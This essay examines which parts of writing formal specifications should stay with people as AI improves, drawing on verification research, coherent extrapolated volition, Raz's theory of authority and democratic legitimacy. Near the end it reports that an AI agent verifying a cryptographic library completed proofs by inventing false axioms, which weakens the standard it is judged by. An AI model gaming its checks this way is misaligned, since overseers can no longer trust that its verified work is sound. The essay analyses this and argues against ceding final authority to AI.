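If AI systems made fewer mistakes, the reviewer's job would also change. Half of the specifications in Siu and colleagues' pool were faulty. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 specifications and 100 are faulty, the same proportion as in the review of 100 Lean specifications. A reviewer who approves everything catches no faulty specifications but is still right 90% of the time. A reviewer who rejects 60 of the faulty specifications and mistakenly rejects 45 of the good ones is right 91.5% of the time, which is only slightly better. But this second reviewer approves 895 specifications, of which 40 are faulty, so the share of faulty specifications falls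 from 10% to about 4.5%. A reviewer with a strong bias towards approving would reduce it much less. Because overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, an organisation that relies on human approval needs to know what share of the faulty specifications its reviewers reject.

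## Arguments about which roles stay with people

Most proposals for dividing this work leave the specification to people and the rest to AI, but their reasons differ. Some proponents think people are better at certain tasks, which could change as AI improves. Others think certain decisions belong to people regardless of how well they make them.

### Reading a short statement above a long proof

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to take over the work of writing proofs within a few years. People would then have to make sure that the proved properties are the ones they care about. *Prediction* gives the seL4 operating-system kernel as an example of how much work proofs take. As of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day for each line of C. Writing a specification takes expertise, but much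 less time than writing the proof. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) gives people the same job in mathematics. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check, but the theorem itself is short. Someone confirming that a formal version of the theorem is faithful has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, but not the proof.

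Having people check formal statements works best when the definitions are few and familiar, unlike those behind the formal classification of finite simple groups. People often misjudged even short statements in the temporal-logic experiments, and AI audits have found mistakes in theorem statements that experts had already reviewed. People read these statements now because somebody has to, and there is little evidence that they will stay better at it than AI.

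In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura gives engineers a larger role, in which they would decide what a system must do, what must stay true while it runs and which failures it must survive. De Moura expects this to become the core of engineering, with AI as a partner. An engineer states a property and AI turns it into a formal statement. If AI can't prove the statement, the engineer may discover that the property needs revision.

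### Supplying the intent

Lahiri argues that if the user is the only oracle for a specification, AI has to ask the user, and Lahiri wants it to learn as much as possible from each answer. This argument for keeping people involved doesn't depend on how well they read.

One way to save the user time on review is to concentrate on the most important properties. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, an AI tool that writes invariants for C++ data structures, and argues that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

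For some software, the user is not the only oracle, because people have already written down most of what they want from it. Lahiri also describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate published standards for network messages into a formal language, and a compiler turns the result into code. 3DGen has produced verified parsers, programs that read such messages, for 20 standard formats.

People may be better than AI at working out what a system should do when nobody has written it down. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented a comparison of people and AI agents given the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The people reformulated the problem repeatedly and settled what it meant before writing anything formal. The agents tended to commit to details too early, and their misunderstandings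 spread into later work. Castillo-Effen calls the agents' results "specifictions" because they resembled specifications but didn't do a specification's job. The findings were preliminary and the agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison shows how AI can fail at this task but not how often it fails now.

### Insights that AI turns into local theories

Some AI safety researchers propose a method called live theory, in which people do their main work before anything is stated formally. It starts from the observation that one technical idea may need several formal versions. For example, the economists Lorenzoni and Werning argue that inflation comes from conflict over relative prices, and they work out the consequences in several models instead of one unified model.

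Under live theory, an expert would write down such an idea informally, as a "theory-prompt". Someone with a particular problem would add a description of it, and AI would produce a formal model for that problem. The proponents compare this to writing conference invitations. An email template has a blank for each guest's name, but a language model can follow one set of instructions to write each guest a different letter. The proponents expect the method to help with concepts such as "deception" and "harm", which still lack an agreed definition.

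The proponents limit the proposal to a middle period in which AI can produce valid mathematics almost instantly and help create definitions, but can't yet judge for itself what is relevant or worthwhile. Such a system would need guidance, as a graduate student does. AI's mathematical ability has reached that level and in some respects passed it. It is less clear whether AI still lacks the judgement, because few studies have tested how well it chooses definitions or questions.

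### Working alongside uneven AI

The mathematician Terence Tao expects people to remain essential because AI is good at some parts of a job and poor at others. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, mathematicians have always had to do everything themselves, from framing a problem and finding a strategy to checking the result and writing it up. They could specialise if AI and proof checkers filled the gaps in their skills. AI might work through billions of data points while people make inspired guesses from a handful.

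Tao warns that the different kinds of work have to speed up together. If AI proposes strategies faster than anyone can check them, untested ideas pile up for mathematicians. A field with stricter checking can therefore make good use of more AI.

This argument applies to a stage in AI's development. If people have a role only because AI can't do something, that role ends once AI can do it, though people may still be needed for other things AI can't do.

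### Stating only the basic goals

*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* takes the contrary view, that people will have to specify a shrinking share of software. It predicts that most new software will serve other programs, whose needs are easier to establish than those of human users. Users can't list every situation that matters and often don't know what is feasible. But a program must have an exact meaning for a computer to run it, and a well-made program comes with its own specification.

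Suppose an AI agent often uses a function that raises any number *x* to any power *n*, and notices that *n* is 13 half the time. It could request a faster function for that power. The new function needs only five multiplications, which give *x*², *x*³, *x*⁶, *x*¹² and finally *x*¹³. No person has to supply its specification, because putting 13 in place of *n* in the old one gives the new requirement, that the result equals *x*¹³.

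The essay imagines clusters of AI agents that deal almost entirely with each other, while a few gatekeepers deal with people. It concedes that writing the specification for the whole system would remain at least as hard as ever. A mistake in that specification could pass into every requirement that AI derives from it, and the cluster would have no human users inside it to notice. The essay also acknowledges that deep learning, the most popular kind of AI today, lacks the readable structure that the argument relies on, and recommends greater use of other methods. Even so, AI could plausibly write the great majority of specifications, leaving people with the small number on which all the others depend.

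### Asking AI to work out the goals

An older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), would have AI find the basic goals too. The paper introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

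In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree. The extrapolation can overrule even a decision that doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become a person without hatred, who would be horrified by the decision. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

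Yudkowsky chose this indirect route because any list of moral principles would leave things out. If people have hundreds of drives and programmers transfer only ten to the AI, it will disregard the rest. A fixed list would also make the programmers' mistakes permanent. The extrapolation is therefore only a starting point for finding out what arrangement people want, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. Strategies that specify how to find the right goals, instead of the goals themselves, are now called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Yudkowsky's proposal as an early version.

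Even this proposal leaves some decisions with people. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI is supposed to keep the options open and wait. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge, just as America in 2000 would have horrified many people from 1800. Yudkowsky left open whether the safeguard was necessary. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricts the proposal to extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals.

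Critics doubt that there is a single answer. *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *Position* (2026) agrees that AI should aim at an ideal instead of people's present choices, but points out that Yudkowsky's standard of correctness requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a minimum that almost any set of goals needs, including accuracy, honesty and predictable rules. Under this minimum, an AI would have to tell the truth even if it concluded that wiser people would approve of some well-meant lies.

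Yudkowsky's design would hand most questions back to people if their wishes diverge as much as these critics expect. Even if their wishes converge, somebody still has to build the starting procedure. Observing people can't determine how that procedure should work, because the same behaviour is consistent with opposite wishes. Yudkowsky accepts that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and the programmers would make it.

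### From describing best to deciding

These proposals raise the possibility of an argument for giving AI the final say:

1. AI will describe what matters to people better than they can.
2. Whoever describes it best should settle the specification.
3. Therefore AI should settle the specification.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

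A person can judge whether a description of their wishes is accurate and still be worse than AI at writing it. One objection is that AI can never do better than the user, because only the user can tell whether a specification matches their intent. But judging a description is different from writing one. Someone who can't remember a word may recognise it at once when a friend suggests it. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people often said that a group statement expressed their view better than their own paragraph did.

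Recognition is a limited test, however. Yudkowsky classifies wishes by their distance from a person's present self. A wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it after an explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, the person couldn't make sense of the wish at all.

If a person quickly agrees with an AI's description of what they want, that is fairly good evidence that the description fits. If they agree after months of argument, the AI may have understood them or may have changed them. And they can't recognize a wish as their own if they find it incomprehensible. AI could therefore become better than people at describing many of their ordinary wishes, and people could confirm that it had. For more distant wishes, they would need other evidence, such as a record of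 how well the AI predicted what people later regretted.

The argument that whoever describes best should also decide is weaker. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows best has a right to rule. For example, a surgeon may know far better than a patient which operation would do the most good, but still needs the patient's consent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this requirement as a direct expression of respect for the patient's autonomy.

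In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) find the same confusion in work on automated decisions. Researchers have written a lot about whether such decisions are fair, but much less about why the people who control the systems are entitled to make those decisions.

Still, greater knowledge sometimes gives people a reason to obey. Passengers on a sinking ship should follow the crew's instructions even if they never agreed to. A good account of authority has to explain why the crew's knowledge gives passengers a stronger reason to obey than the surgeon's knowledge gives patients.

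### When knowing better gives authority

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The legal philosopher's answer, called the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People act on the reasons that apply to them better if they follow the authority than if they don't.
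- On the matter in question, it is more important to act on those reasons well than to decide for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.

An authority that meets these conditions does more than advise. Its directive takes the place of opposing reasons that the person would otherwise weigh.

AI could meet all three conditions on some technical matters. Suppose an AI system has analysed thousands of battery fires and sets the voltage limits for a home charger. The owners want a safe house, the system can identify safe limits better than they can, and hardly anyone thinks it important to choose the limits personally. If the system sets the limits by weighing what matters to the owners, Raz's account favours leaving the choice to the system.

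Suppose that an AI system picks the career a person will find most satisfying 90% of the time, and that people choosing for themselves do so 70% of the time. The system would choose better, but it may be more important that people choose for themselves. Raz describes people with autonomy as "part creators of their own moral world", because their projects, commitments and relationships partly determine what is valuable for them. Someone who becomes a nurse gains reasons to care about a particular hospital and its patients, and no one could have found those reasons beforehand.

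Raz's condition that an authority must weigh the right reasons excludes some systems that give good results. A company's system might choose a specification only because it raises revenue. Even if that specification happened to suit users, the system would lack authority because it did not weigh the users' reasons.

Raz also writes that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work imply it need not be, and that neither reading supports everything Raz wants to claim. If people must have a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate, they still rely on their own judgement when they obey it. But then a government couldn't base its authority on true beliefs about the good if its citizens don't share those beliefs. Without the requirement it could, but people's obedience would no longer have to rest on their own judgement.

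This dispute matters for AI because a very capable system may be right in ways that people can't confirm. *Cognitive Comparability* notes that people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning if they can assess its track record, but a large enough gap in ability could prevent them from doing even that. A record for charger limits would be easy to keep by counting fires, but it is much harder to say what would count as a good record on what a society should value.

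Other philosophers think Raz gives expertise too much weight. Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that helping people comply better with their own reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A person might save more money by treating a shrewd friend's suggestions as orders, but this wouldn't seem to give the friend a right to issue orders. Rondel argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) that the service conception can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could provide the missing connection between rulers and ruled. But in Kirby's reading, Raz gives consent only a small role, enough to legitimize an authority that nearly meets the other conditions.

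So even an account on which better judgement can create authority supports letting AI settle specifications only where people mainly need the right answer and, on the stricter reading, can tell that AI provides it. That is too limited to support the general claim that whoever describes best should decide.

### Goals that people form by stating them

The argument for AI authority also assumes that people already have a goal for AI to describe, but people often form their goal while trying to put it into words. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* notes that software teams show users successive drafts because users can't think of every relevant case in advance.

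Suppose a town's residents ask for a library that is "open to everyone". When they draft the rules, they have to choose between keeping the main room quiet and letting teenagers meet there after school. Many residents may never have thought about this. An AI system that knew their wishes perfectly the day before would not have found an answer, because they didn't have one yet. Yudkowsky similarly thinks it unlikely that a grand theory exists that answers every moral question, so people will have to find some answers by making the decision.

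The reply is that people can also form goals by reacting to someone else's proposals. An AI system could show the residents three sets of rules and describe an ordinary afternoon under each. The residents might then think more carefully than they would with a blank page. This seems right, but it supports using AI to offer alternatives rather than to deliver a finished rule.

Predicting a decision also does not replace making it. An AI system might correctly predict that the residents would choose a quiet room after two meetings. If it imposed the rule without the meetings, the losing side would have no chance to persuade anyone, and the winners might never hear why the teenagers needed somewhere to go. For a minor matter such as the wording of overdue notices, most residents would probably be glad to skip the meetings.

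### Rules for everyone

The rules for a widely used AI system affect many people who never asked for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes whether a system has the right objectives from whether anyone had the authority to set and enforce them. A system can have the right objectives even if the people it affects never authorised them.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains how the case for giving the public a say can rest on uncertainty. If people were certain which rules were right, that would justify following them. They aren't certain, and may not even know how to find out, so they need a different justification, which giving everyone affected a say is meant to provide.

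This argument would weaken if AI discovered the right rules, but only if people could know that it had. Otherwise they would be as uncertain as before. *Cognitive Comparability* describes two other defences of democracy, which progress in AI would affect differently. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group deliberating together gets better results than individual experts, however capable they are. A good enough AI system could make that claim false. John Rawls argues that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and better results alone wouldn't satisfy that condition.

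Who takes part can also change what the rules contain. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's own did. The paper argues that a company doesn't gain democratic authority by thinking hard about its constitution.

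In practice, people can't all consent to every rule, and those who take part will disagree. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for national AI models, in which participants draft, test, criticise and refine the constitution over many rounds. The procedure can't guarantee unanimity, but people who lose an argument in one round can raise it again in the next. AI could do much of the drafting without undermining the procedure, as long as people can reject what it writes.

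### Writing the standard for one's own work

If an AI system writes the specification that others will use to judge its work, it can get a better result by improving the work or by weakening the specification. Weakening the specification may be easier. For example, the agent verifying a cryptographic library finished some of its proofs by inventing false axioms. The problem remains as systems become more capable, because stronger optimisers find more loopholes. De Moura sees a similar conflict of interest if one company supplies both the AI that writes software and the tools that verify it.

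This argument supports separating the two jobs, but it doesn't by itself show that people should do either of them. A different developer's AI could write the standard, which would remove the most obvious incentive to cheat. People have conflicts of interest too, since a company may prefer lenient rules for its own product.

But somebody then has to decide what the second system should count as a good standard. Adding a third system to judge the second only repeats the problem, and systems with similar training may overlook the same faults. At some point the standard has to come from someone whose claim to set it doesn't depend on another system's approval, such as the people who will live with the results.

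Extrapolated volition is vulnerable to this objection because it lets the AI rewrite the procedure that guides it. Yudkowsky's safeguard is a general rule that people should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. Before irrevocably starting the AI, the programmers would have to confirm that it was much better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. Someone other than the AI would have to choose the test used to confirm this.

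### Tasks and decisions

People hold some of these roles only because they are better at them than AI or because AI isn't yet reliable. Other decisions belong to people regardless of their skill, such as a patient's decision about whether to have an operation.

| Role | Why people have it | What would happen if AI became clearly better at it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding invariants and proofs | Skill, where they still have an advantage | AI would take over |
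| Translating a request into a formal statement | Skill | AI would take over |
| Noticing missing requirements | Knowledge of the situation | AI would do most of it |
| Checking that a statement matches what someone meant | Skill, and knowing their own intent | AI would do most of the checking, but the person could still reject the statement |
| Choosing goals for one's own life | Autonomy | The person would still choose, with AI's advice |
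| Approving rules for everyone | The need for consent | The public would still approve them |
| Setting the standard for judging an AI system | Independence from the system, and having to live with the results | Other AI systems could draft it, but people would still approve it |

Miranda suggests that AI may never be able to ask the right questions for people, because knowing what a human wants may require being human. That is doubtful, since AI can already predict many human choices better than experts' models do. Miranda also doubts that people can outsource wanting itself, which is more convincing. Even if someone knows exactly what a friend would enjoy for dinner, the friend is still the one who wants it.

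People can keep control of a decision even if AI helps them make it or sometimes makes it for them. They could let AI settle thousands of specifications, as long as they can inspect the results, change their minds and take the work back. Yudkowsky similarly opposes starting with irreversible steps, because the programmers would then have to get everything right on the first attempt.

People can also keep a decision in name only, if they have the authority to reject a specification but can't tell when they should.
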